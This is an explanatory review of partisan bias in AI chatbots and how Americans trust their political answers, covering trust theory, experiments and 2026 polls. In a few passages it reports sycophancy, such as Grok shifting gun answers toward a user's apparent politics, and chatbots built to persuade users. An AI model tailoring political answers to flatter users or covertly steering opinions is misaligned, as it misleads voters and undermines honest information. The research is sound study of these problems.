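# Partisan bias in AI language models and public trust in their answers

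## Trust, partisan bias and how a language model is trained

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Hundreds of millions of people now get answers to political questions from chatbots, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Researchers study partisan bias, meaning whether those answers favour one party or ideology, and trust, meaning when people believe them. A growing number of studies examine both by looking at what users do when a chatbot favours one side or seems to.

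Suppose two American voters, Ruth, a Democrat, and Dale, a Republican, each ask a chatbot whether the United States should require a background check for every gun sale. The chatbot gives both the same short answer: yes, because checks keep some guns away from people who are legally barred from owning them and put little burden on lawful buyers. The answer leaves out the objection that such a rule is hard to enforce without a register of gun owners. Ruth believes the answer, but Dale doesn't because he thinks it gives only one side's case.

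The reply in this invented case is a default answer, the kind a model gives when it has no instructions about political stance. Ruth and Dale read the same text, so any difference between them comes from the readers. Real users may not read identical text. Timoneda had scripted users reveal their views on abortion to six systems and then ask about access to guns. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted its gun answers toward the user's apparent politics. The other five did not, and one of them, Google's Gemma, declined to answer the question every time.

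### Trust, reliance, approval and persuasion

Trust is a person's willingness to accept a source's answer without checking it, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. The idea comes largely from work on autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Dale faces uncertainty because he cannot easily check the claim about background checks, and he is vulnerable because he might cast a vote he regrets if the claim is wrong.

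Reliance means acting on an answer, whatever one says about trusting it. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Ruth trusts the reply but does not act on it, because she made up her mind about guns years ago. Dale distrusts it, but he has no other summary to hand the night before a ballot measure, so he bases his vote on it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly rated AI below human experts but used it more, for reasons of access and privacy: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The student interviews are evidence that this happens, but not of how common it is among voters.

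People approve of an answer when they judge it fair, helpful or well made. If the chatbot had given Dale a balanced answer that set out each side's case without taking a side, he might have approved of it and still wanted to check its facts. Liberals and conservatives can also approve of the same answer while still disagreeing about the issue. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected both groups' scores for AI responses on 20 issues, and on every issue at least one response scored above 0.60 with both.

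Persuasion is a change of opinion that the answer causes. Ruth trusts the reply and approves of it, but it has not persuaded her, because she already agreed. Dale could move a little toward background checks and trust the chatbot less for having pushed him. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found a similar pattern when people talked with chatbots that had a partisan identity. Chatbots whose stance clashed with that identity reduced polarization but lowered trust in AI, compared with a chatbot from the participant's own side that agreed with them. A researcher who measured only trust would have judged the intervention a failure. Long exposure does not guarantee persuasion, as the title of the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) states.

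### When more trust is worse

Whether Dale should trust the chatbot more depends on how good its answers are. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the source. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

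Nearly 36% of the answers that four leading chatbots gave about elections contained at least one factual error in a test by the company Forum AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A voter who accepts 100 such answers unchecked takes in about 36 that contain a mistake, while one who rejects them all loses about 64 sound answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A campaign to raise everyone's trust would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Being able to tell good answers from bad ones helps voters avoid both.

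That ability has to work task by task. NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The two tests used different questions and standards, so their results cannot be compared exactly, but a single level of "trust in AI" would hardly suit both.

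Making people warier of AI does not necessarily lead them to use it more carefully. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on health questions, cites evidence that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Seven reported that their interventions improved it, five that they made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Many other studies do not test calibration, and a single question about how much people trust AI cannot measure it. To test it, researchers must make a system more or less trustworthy and see whether people's reliance changes accordingly, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains.

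Trust is harder to calibrate for political answers than for autopilots because some political questions have no correct answer. People can match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy on factual questions, such as how many barred gun buyers a background check stops. But how much inconvenience to lawful buyers is acceptable depends on values, and the nearest substitute for accuracy is whether the chatbot represents each side's case fairly. An experiment in which people trust balanced answers more therefore does not by itself show that their trust is better calibrated.

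### What people mean by bias

Dale calls the reply biased. People use the word for results from tests of a model, for readers' impressions and for accusations in political disputes, and these often disagree.

A partisan lean is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one party or ideology, so establishing one takes many answers. For the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions, capped each answer at 30 words and sorted the arguments by hand. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. Both companies said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the test did not resemble ordinary use. The choice of test affects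 the result. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes. One showed a clear move to the right since earlier testing, while the other classed it as an "establishment liberal".

An average can also hide how a model behaves. Timoneda points out that a mean of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 may come from a model that refuses every question, or from one that gives liberals liberal answers and conservatives conservative ones. The second pattern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

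Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in an answer, whether or not a test of the model finds one. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba called for abolishing the death penalty on grounds of fairness and the value of life. Readers placed the answer on the left. It left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, much as the reply to Dale left out the problem of enforcement. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the study, warns that an answer can look neutral and be wrong, or look slanted and be right.

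People who accuse AI models of bias have a stake in the matter. President Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models when he signed an order on federal purchasing, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The only example of dogma in its definition of neutrality is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left. The NRA (2026), the gun-rights lobby, dismissed chatbot answers as "the same old liberal platitudes dressed up as legitimate facts". Democrats feared that the order would tilt AI to the right. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to accuse other models of bias, and xAI presented Grok as the alternative to "woke" assistants. Such accusations may be correct, and Schaul's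 results support the claim that several models lean left. But in the same test, Grok also took a wholly left-leaning position more often than a right-leaning one.

### How developers build a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After pretraining, it can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda notes that a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

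Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it prompts paired with the replies they want, and it learns to respond in the same way to new prompts. Around 13,000 pairs have been enough, and in one case about 1,000. The model then writes several answers to one prompt, typically four to nine, and paid workers rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant, on 33,000 prompts. Developers then adjust the assistant's weights so that it produces answers with higher scores. Some developers now let another AI model do part of the ranking.

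Before each conversation the developer also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The developer can use it to instruct the model to stay neutral on politics without changing the model's weights. Neutrality training does change the weights, to make the model treat political sides evenly. Filters may then block a request or alter an answer before the user sees it. Ruth and Dale therefore use a product that combines a model with everything the company has added to it, and a test of the model with a different system prompt may not match what they see. Partisan bias could enter at any of these stages, and showing which ones matter requires separate evidence.

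### How to read the experiments

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) follows the usual design. Participants stated their belief about a topic and their general trust in AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see a warning or no warning. Everyone talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, for at least three exchanges, and answered the same questions again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the warning or from chance. Polls don't randomly assign people, so if a poll finds that people who distrust chatbots also use them less, it cannot show which caused which.

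Some experiments instead compare each person's own responses to different chatbots. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), every participant checked four headlines with a model whose political lean matched their own (congruent) and four with a model of the opposite lean (incongruent). This design needs fewer people, but the first chatbot may affect how people react to the second. Studies can also mean different things by "trust". Before and after the conversation, these participants rated how much they trusted each *headline* on a five-point scale, and a change in that rating is closer to persuasion than to trust in the chatbot.

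Preregistration means depositing a dated plan of the outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. It keeps researchers from running many tests and reporting only the one that worked. Timoneda filed such a plan in July 2026 and labels the analyses outside it as exploratory. *Challenging Partisan Expectations* reports the fall in trust described above, but that finding was not preregistered, so it needs to be replicated before it counts as evidence as strong as a planned result.

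Effect size tells how large a difference is. A common measure, d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group's trust averages 55 out of 100, the other's averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At a d of 0.5, called medium, the figure is about 64%.

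A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero leaves open the possibility of no effect. Timoneda measured how far answers on abortion moved toward the user's side, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each step along a five-step range of user identity. For OpenAI's GPT, the estimate was 0.79, based on 649 answers, with an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.85. Claude rarely took a position, so its estimate of 0.30 came from only 65 answers, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.54. That result is compatible with almost no movement or with a good deal of it.

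Most of the evidence comes from US studies that sort people into Democrats and Republicans and either group independents separately or leave them out. Some work comes from elsewhere. Researchers led from the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested several leading chatbots in early 2026 and urged people to use them "critically and with caution". Timoneda included Catalan independence among the test topics and found that models did not always respond to it as they did to an American dispute. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek refused 76 percent of the time on abortion but only 35 percent on Catalonia. "Congruent" is also harder to define where six or eight parties compete, because a model can be close to one party on taxes and another on immigration. In a country whose parties do not divide over guns, Ruth and Dale might have no partisan reason to read the reply differently.

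## How people decide whether to trust a source

Neither Ruth nor Dale checked the chatbot's claim about background checks before deciding whether to believe it. Readers who cannot check an answer judge it by other signs, such as the source's reputation, how well the answer fits what they already think, or whether it cites anything. Psychologists and economists developed theories about these signs long before chatbots existed, mostly by studying newspapers, television and advertising. Most of these theories imply that a partisan lean can make readers trust a source somewhat less, but they disagree about which readers lose trust and whether the lean has to be real.

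### Reputation

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article dealt with whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students were told it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions on this and three other topics five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

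In Hovland and Weiss's study, readers learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84% on a quiz after trusted sources and 82% after distrusted ones. But trusted sources moved opinion toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases (moves toward it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% for distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust interferes with accepting a message but not with learning it: "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". On this theory, a reader who thinks a chatbot is partisan will still learn its arguments.

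Reputation also affected how fair the articles seemed. Students who trusted the source and already agreed with the article found its conclusion justified in 72% of cases, compared with 37% for students who read the same text but distrusted the source and did not already agree. People's ratings of a chatbot's answer may therefore partly reflect their opinion of the company behind it.

Four weeks later the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with them had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving both with a net change of roughly 12 to 14%. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect" and suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with where they read it. If that holds for chatbots, Dale's distrust protects him on the night he reads the reply but much less a month later. The evidence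 is thin, since the main analysis covers only 61 students. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether trusted sources gained influence or distrusted ones lost it. Hovland and Weiss chose sources that could plausibly have argued either side. They expected no sleeper effect where people think of a source and its position together, which may be the case for a chatbot that is notorious for its politics.

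People can doubt a source they consider honest if they think it is biased. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argue that researchers had wrongly treated bias and untrustworthiness as the same thing. In an interview with Courthouse News, Wallace gave the example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around, whom nobody believes even though nobody thinks she is lying. Many users may similarly see a chatbot as well informed and with no reason to lie, but biased by its training. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" the chatbot will mix their view of its honesty with their view of its bias.

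### Slant in the eye of the reader

Hovland and Weiss's students largely agreed about which sources deserved trust, but political opponents often disagree, even when they have just watched the same broadcast. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The coverage dealt largely with Israel's responsibility for the deaths. Students rated the programmes on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the news favoured the other side.

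Vallone and colleagues found evidence for two causes of the groups' disagreement about bias. First, the groups applied different standards. A viewer who believes the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find an even-handed account unfair. Second, the groups noticed or remembered different content. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, so the difference in standards had its own effect.

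The theory predicts that people will still perceive some slant even if developers remove all partisan bias. If the chatbot had given both voters a balanced answer, Dale, who considers the problem of enforcement decisive, could object that it gave a weak case equal space. Ruth could object that it presented a sensible rule as an open question. Complaints from both sides are therefore poor evidence of whether an answer is neutral or slanted. Vallone and colleagues declined to say which group of students was closer to the truth.

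Scores of later experiments and surveys have found hostile media effects on other subjects, but people do not always see hostility. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters, and 66% called the media generally fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% said it worked against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed people individual articles about the campaign and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few of them still cared. In the Beirut study, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. Users who follow an issue closely should therefore be the most likely to see a chatbot's answers as biased against their side, and many users asking about an unfamiliar ballot measure may notice no slant.

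According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people's wishes and loyalties affect how hard they look for flaws in evidence, although they still need reasons they find respectable. Vallone and colleagues describe an experiment that two of them published with Charles Lord in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which together gave mixed results on whether the penalty deters crime. Each side accepted the study it liked and found faults in the other study's method, and the two sides ended further apart than they began.

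People can therefore be expected to scrutinize a chatbot more closely when its politics conflict with theirs than when they match. Consistent with this, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that users who were warned that ChatGPT leaned against their party wrote more and argued back more. Motivated scrutiny can have good results. Dale noticed that the chatbot had left out the problem of enforcement, a real omission that Ruth had no motive to look for. But the scrutiny is poorly calibrated, because how much an answer receives depends on the reader's side and hardly at all on the answer's quality.

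### Neutral machine or hidden persuader

People also use quick rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics. In work on persuasion, Chaiken (1980) contrasted processing a message in detail with relying on simple rules. A reader who uses a rule such as "experts are usually right" doesn't need to follow the argument. Sundar (2008) applied the idea to digital media in *The MAIN Model*, proposing that features of the technology itself trigger credibility judgments, often without the user noticing. One such rule is the machine heuristic, the assumption that information chosen or written by a machine is objective because no human ideology or self-interest has distorted it.

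On this theory, readers trust a chatbot with a partisan lean more than they would trust a newspaper columnist who wrote the same paragraph. Readers on both sides should show this extra trust, and it should disappear when they are reminded of the people behind the chatbot, for example by a news story about the company's politics. The rule is partly right, since a program has no career to advance. But the texts, raters and instructions that shape a model all come from people, so a user who relies on the rule will miss any lean those people introduced.

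In their 1994 persuasion knowledge model, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over a lifetime what advertisers, salespeople and politicians want and which tactics they use. When people recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently. For example, they may see a shop assistant's compliment as part of a sales pitch. Applied to chatbots, the theory implies that trust depends more on a chatbot's apparent purpose than on its political lean. A user may read a one-sided answer as plain information until she suspects that the company wants to influence how people vote, and then become wary even though she agrees with the answer. She may also never suspect this, because people have had only a few years to learn how chatbots work, compared with decades for advertisements.

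Early evidence for such wariness comes from a 1940s Army film. Viewers who thought it was meant as propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was meant to inform. But Hovland and Weiss pointed out that the suspicious viewers may simply have been people who resist all mass media. The study had not randomly assigned viewers to be suspicious, and that weakness was one reason for the experiment with *Pravda*.

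### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Distrust between political camps can arise without the hostile media effect or motivated reasoning. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that even readers without these biases would come to trust sources that agree with them. When readers cannot check a report, they can still judge how likely a good source would have been to make it. A report that contradicts something they have good reason to believe is more likely to come from a bad source.

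A reader might be 80% sure of some claim A and think a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time, like a coin toss. The source then reports "not A". A good source would report this if A is true and the source has made a mistake, or if A is false and the source is right.

Chance that a good source reports "not A" = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

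Chance that a useless source reports "not A" = 0.50

Because the reader began with even odds, the new belief that the source is good is the first number divided by the sum of both:

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 0.34

The reader's confidence in the source falls from 50% to 34%. If the source reports "A" instead, the two chances are 0.74 and 0.50, and confidence rises to 60%. For a reader who is only 20% sure of A, the results are reversed, so a single report of "A" leaves the first reader 60% confident in the source and the second 34% confident, even if the source is honest and has no lean.

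Before the report in this example, both readers expect the source to be right 70% of the time on average, so its answer of "A" multiplies each reader's odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The first reader goes from 80% to 90% sure of A. The second goes from 20% to 37%, a larger move in percentage points, but comes to trust the source less. The same combination occurred in the experiment in which chatbots reduced polarization but lowered trust in AI, and in principle it can happen even when people reason rationally.

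The loss of trust carries over to the next question. If the source then reports on an unrelated claim, its report multiplies the first reader's odds by about 2.8 and the second's by only about 1.8. A source can also gain undeserved trust by agreeing with people. Suppose a chatbot repeats whatever each user believes, and two users hold opposite views on five separate claims, each with 80% confidence. By the same arithmetic, after hearing their own five views repeated, both users will be 88% confident that the chatbot is good.

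Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, extended the idea to people who follow many issues over time. In their mathematical model, people judge each source by how closely its reports track their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be free of bias. Even a small bias can then greatly distort trust if their reasoning is also weak. Suppose that a person's own conclusions correlate only 0.10 with the truth. A perfect source's reports would then correlate 0.10 with those conclusions, and an uninformed source's reports would normally correlate 0. Now suppose the person's conclusions also correlate 0.05 with their party's positions. The reports of an uninformed source that repeats the party line will correlate 0.05 with those conclusions, half as much as the perfect source's, so the person will infer that the source has real knowledge.

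In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, people can end up trusting an unreliable source on their own side more than an accurate neutral one. Giving them a wider range of sources may help, change nothing, or make the problem worse. Gentzkow and colleagues offer the result as a possible explanation for the partisan divide in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. These figures are consistent with the model but don't confirm it, because party loyalty alone would also produce them.

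The argument depends on readers never finding out who was right. If the reader in the first example begins by testing the source on three unrelated facts and finds it correct each time, the reader's confidence that the source is good rises from 50% to 85%, and a later report of "not A" lowers it only to 75%. Chatbots could build up trust in this way because they answer so many checkable questions about recipes, spreadsheets and opening hours. They may not deserve that trust on political subjects, because a model can be accurate about recipes and still be politically biased about guns.

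### What a known lean is worth

A reader who knows about a source's lean can correct for it by treating answers that fit the lean as weaker evidence than answers that go against it. Suppose a source that favours claim A says "A" 95% of the time when A is true and 50% of the time when A is false. When it says "A", the reader should multiply the odds on A by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. When it says "not A", the reader should multiply the odds against A by 0.50/0.05, or 10. A reader who starts at even odds should therefore be 66% sure of A after hearing "A" and 9% sure of A after hearing "not A".

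A reader who mistakes this source for an impartial one that is right 90% of the time will multiply the odds by 9 on hearing "A" and end up 90% sure, when only 66% was warranted. The machine heuristic encourages this mistake. A source that says "A" whatever the facts are has a ratio of 1, so its answer shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Newspaper readers seem to correct for a paper's bias roughly as they should. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, treated an endorsement as a report on which candidate is better, made by a newspaper with a known lean. A right-leaning paper, on this view, needs stronger evidence than a left-leaning one before it endorses a Democrat. Using daily surveys of 32,014 people before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, they compared readers interviewed before their paper's endorsement with similar readers interviewed after it. Endorsements won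 over some readers, and more when they went against the paper's lean. Endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no influence. Among the 20 largest papers, the least credible endorsements in the 2000 election were the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsement of George W. Bush, which each persuaded less than 1% of readers (Brown University, 2011).

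The study is observational, and only about 12% of its sample answered after an endorsement, but it covers real voters choosing between real candidates, which few laboratory experiments do. Its main limitation for chatbots is that newspaper readers can learn a paper's politics from years of front pages and past endorsements, and Knight and Chiang's theory assumes that they know it. Chatbot users have less evidence of a model's politics. Developers replace models often, and a model can lean on one issue and refuse to discuss another. Grok's answers on guns also shifted with the user's apparent politics, so users could not discount them for a fixed lean.

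### Citations and confident wording

Some cues to trust have nothing to do with party. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 conference paper by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, reported an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. About half of those who saw citations got relevant links, and the others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Hovering over a citation revealed its web address.

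Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues also state that even random citations raised trust, but their one direct test does not support this. Trust ratings averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, which is not a reliable difference. It remains unclear whether random citations raise trust when people don't check them. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treated more than 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

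People checked the citations in just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). Those who checked gave lower ratings, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. The study did not assign anyone to check, so it does not prove that checking reduces trust. At this rate, a citation can reassure nine readers for every one who checks it. Even a reader who confirms that the citations are genuine may miss political bias, because a one-sided answer can carry five accurate citations that all come from the same side.

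People trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that people phrased their political questions to fit what they already believed and liked the replies for that reason. If so, people who ask political questions, who are the most exposed to partisan bias, cause some of that bias by how they phrase their questions. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary the phrasing and used ChatGPT to sort the questions into political and non-political.

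People also take confident wording as a cue. In a small experiment, 24 people answered 20 trivia questions with a chatbot's help. They rated it as more competent when it sounded certain than when it hedged in the first person ("I think"). They were also more likely to prefer Google as their main source when it hedged this way than when it spoke with certainty as "the system", so the wording affected reliance as well as stated trust. However, an uncertain chatbot seemed more honest when it said "I" than when it called itself "the system". The experiment was small and covered only trivia, so it is no more than suggestive about politics. Still, it suggests that balanced answers may seem less competent because they have to present contested questions as contested. Developers who train models on people's ratings face the same difficulty, because raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

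### Where the theories conflict

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for balanced answers. The hostile media effect predicts that committed partisans on both sides will see a slant against themselves, while the machine heuristic predicts that both sides will accept the answer as objective. Gentzkow and Shapiro's account implies that readers' trust in the source should hardly change, because an answer that takes no side gives them nothing to agree or disagree with. In older research on news, some studies found that people rate unbiased sources as more credible, while others suggest that people may prefer a biased source that shares their views.

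The theories' predictions divide differently when a chatbot shares the user's political lean. Motivated reasoning predicts that Ruth will trust a left-leaning model more than a neutral one, and so does the Bayesian account if she is unsure how good the model is. But under the Bayesian account, if she knows the model leans left, she should give its left-leaning answers less weight, because it would probably have given them anyway. Persuasion knowledge also predicts some wariness if she thinks somebody built in the lean on purpose. Experiments can test these predictions against each other by using a model that leans toward the user and varying whether the user knows it does.

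Now suppose a model with a left-leaning reputation tells both voters that background checks achieve little. If they correct for its known lean, as Knight and Chiang's newspaper readers did, both should find this answer unusually convincing. Motivated reasoning predicts that Dale will welcome the answer and Ruth will look for mistakes in it. On the Bayesian account, Ruth may move toward the answer but think less of the model.

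The theories also predict different responses to warnings. If a warning that a chatbot leans left makes Dale resist and leaves Ruth as receptive as before, that is evidence for motivated reasoning. Persuasion knowledge predicts more caution from both, at least if the warning suggests an intent to influence them. Readers who correct ideally for bias would give less weight to the chatbot's left-leaning answers and more to its right-leaning ones.

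Gentzkow and colleagues' 2024 model implies that knowledge should help people judge sources, because small biases distort trust most when a person's own reasoning is weak. But Vallone and colleagues found that the students who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias. The two are compatible if those students were overconfident, which the model allows for, or if they did notice more omissions. Self-rated knowledge cannot distinguish between these explanations.

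The last disagreement is about how long distrust of a source affects people. Hovland and Weiss's results suggest that within a month, a source's bad reputation no longer makes its message less persuasive. In the Bayesian accounts, a reader who has come to trust a source less is also less swayed by what it reports on the next question. Both could be true of the same person, who might come to accept a chatbot's old answer while still refusing to believe its new ones. An experiment that ends with the conversation would detect neither effect.

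## What the public says and does: polls and records of use

A person can distrust chatbots and still use one to decide how to vote. American pollsters asked about both trust and use several times in 2026, so we can see how common each is and whether Republicans and Democrats differ. People also ask chatbots questions publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, where researchers can count them.

### Use for news and elections

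About half of American adults use chatbots, and Republicans and Democrats use them at almost the same rate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. It found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used a chatbot, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini, and about a tenth or fewer used each of Grok and Claude.

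Far fewer people get news from chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% did so at least sometimes in late August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. In an earlier Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of adults said they turn first to a news organisation they prefer for breaking news, 28% to a search engine and 1% to a chatbot.

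In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the November midterm elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. Eight percent is roughly 20 million adults, enough to matter in close races if the chatbots' answers changed votes, but the survey did not measure whether they did.

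In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates. 15% said they were likely to and 58% said they were very unlikely to, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Change Research recruited registered voters through online advertisements and text messages and asked about their plans, while Pew asked a panel representing all adults what they were doing. Some voters may also have planned to ask a chatbot but did not. The difference between 15% in May and 8% in October therefore does not show that people lost interest.

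Many more people read AI answers that they did not ask for. Google and other search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). In the same Pew survey of 5,166 adults, 59% said they see them often, up from 45% in 2025, according to the news digest Plainspoke (2026). In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates. Nobody knows how many of those searches bring up an AI summary, but a voter who would never open ChatGPT may well read one. Polls that cover only chatbots therefore miss much of the public's exposure to AI answers about politics.

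### How much people say they trust the answers

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked the fullest set of trust questions, in a poll of 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, funded the poll. In *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 11% of adults said they got information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. The share who said they never did fell from 69% to 51%.

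Of these surveys, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) comes closest to a direct question about political bias. The firm Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 people in early June how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events.

The results of these polls differ widely because the pollsters asked about different things:

| What people judged | Poll | Result |
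|---|---|---|
| Information about the government from an AI chatbot | AP-NORC, July–August | 7% trust it a great deal or quite a bit, 22% a moderate amount, 71% only a little or not at all |
| Whether information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | AP-NORC, July–August | 9% extremely or very confident, 41% somewhat, 49% not very or not at all |
| AI summaries in search results | Pew, August, as reported by Plainspoke | 58% of those who have seen them trust them at least some |
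| Accurate and unbiased information about politics from AI | The Center Square, June | 57% trust it not very much or not at all |
| AI answers about candidates, compared with the candidates' own information | Change Research, May | 14% find AI more accurate, 36% the candidates, 14% both equally, 36% neither |

Depending on the poll, the share of Americans who trust AI could be reported as 7% or 58%. Much of the gap comes from the answer scale. Counting "a moderate amount" as trust raises the first figure to 29%. Pew also asked only people who had seen the AI summaries. Those summaries cover every subject, so the answers may have little to do with politics.

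Small changes in wording can also create a false trend. AP-NORC (2026) said in a press release that use of AI-powered search results had risen from 7% to 15% since 2024. But in the full results, these numbers are the shares of people who trusted AI a great deal or quite a bit to report the election outcome accurately. The question also changed, from "an artificial intelligence, or AI, chatbot" in 2024 to "AI-powered search results" in 2026, so the increase may come partly from people trusting search engines more than chatbots.

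Polls that repeated much the same questions found that reported trust in AI has risen. The share of people with high trust in chatbots for information about the government rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2026, and the share at least somewhat confident that AI information is factual rose from 35% to 50%. Chatbots still ranked last among the 15 sources on AP-NORC's list, behind businesses (9%), social media (12%) and public broadcasters (27%).

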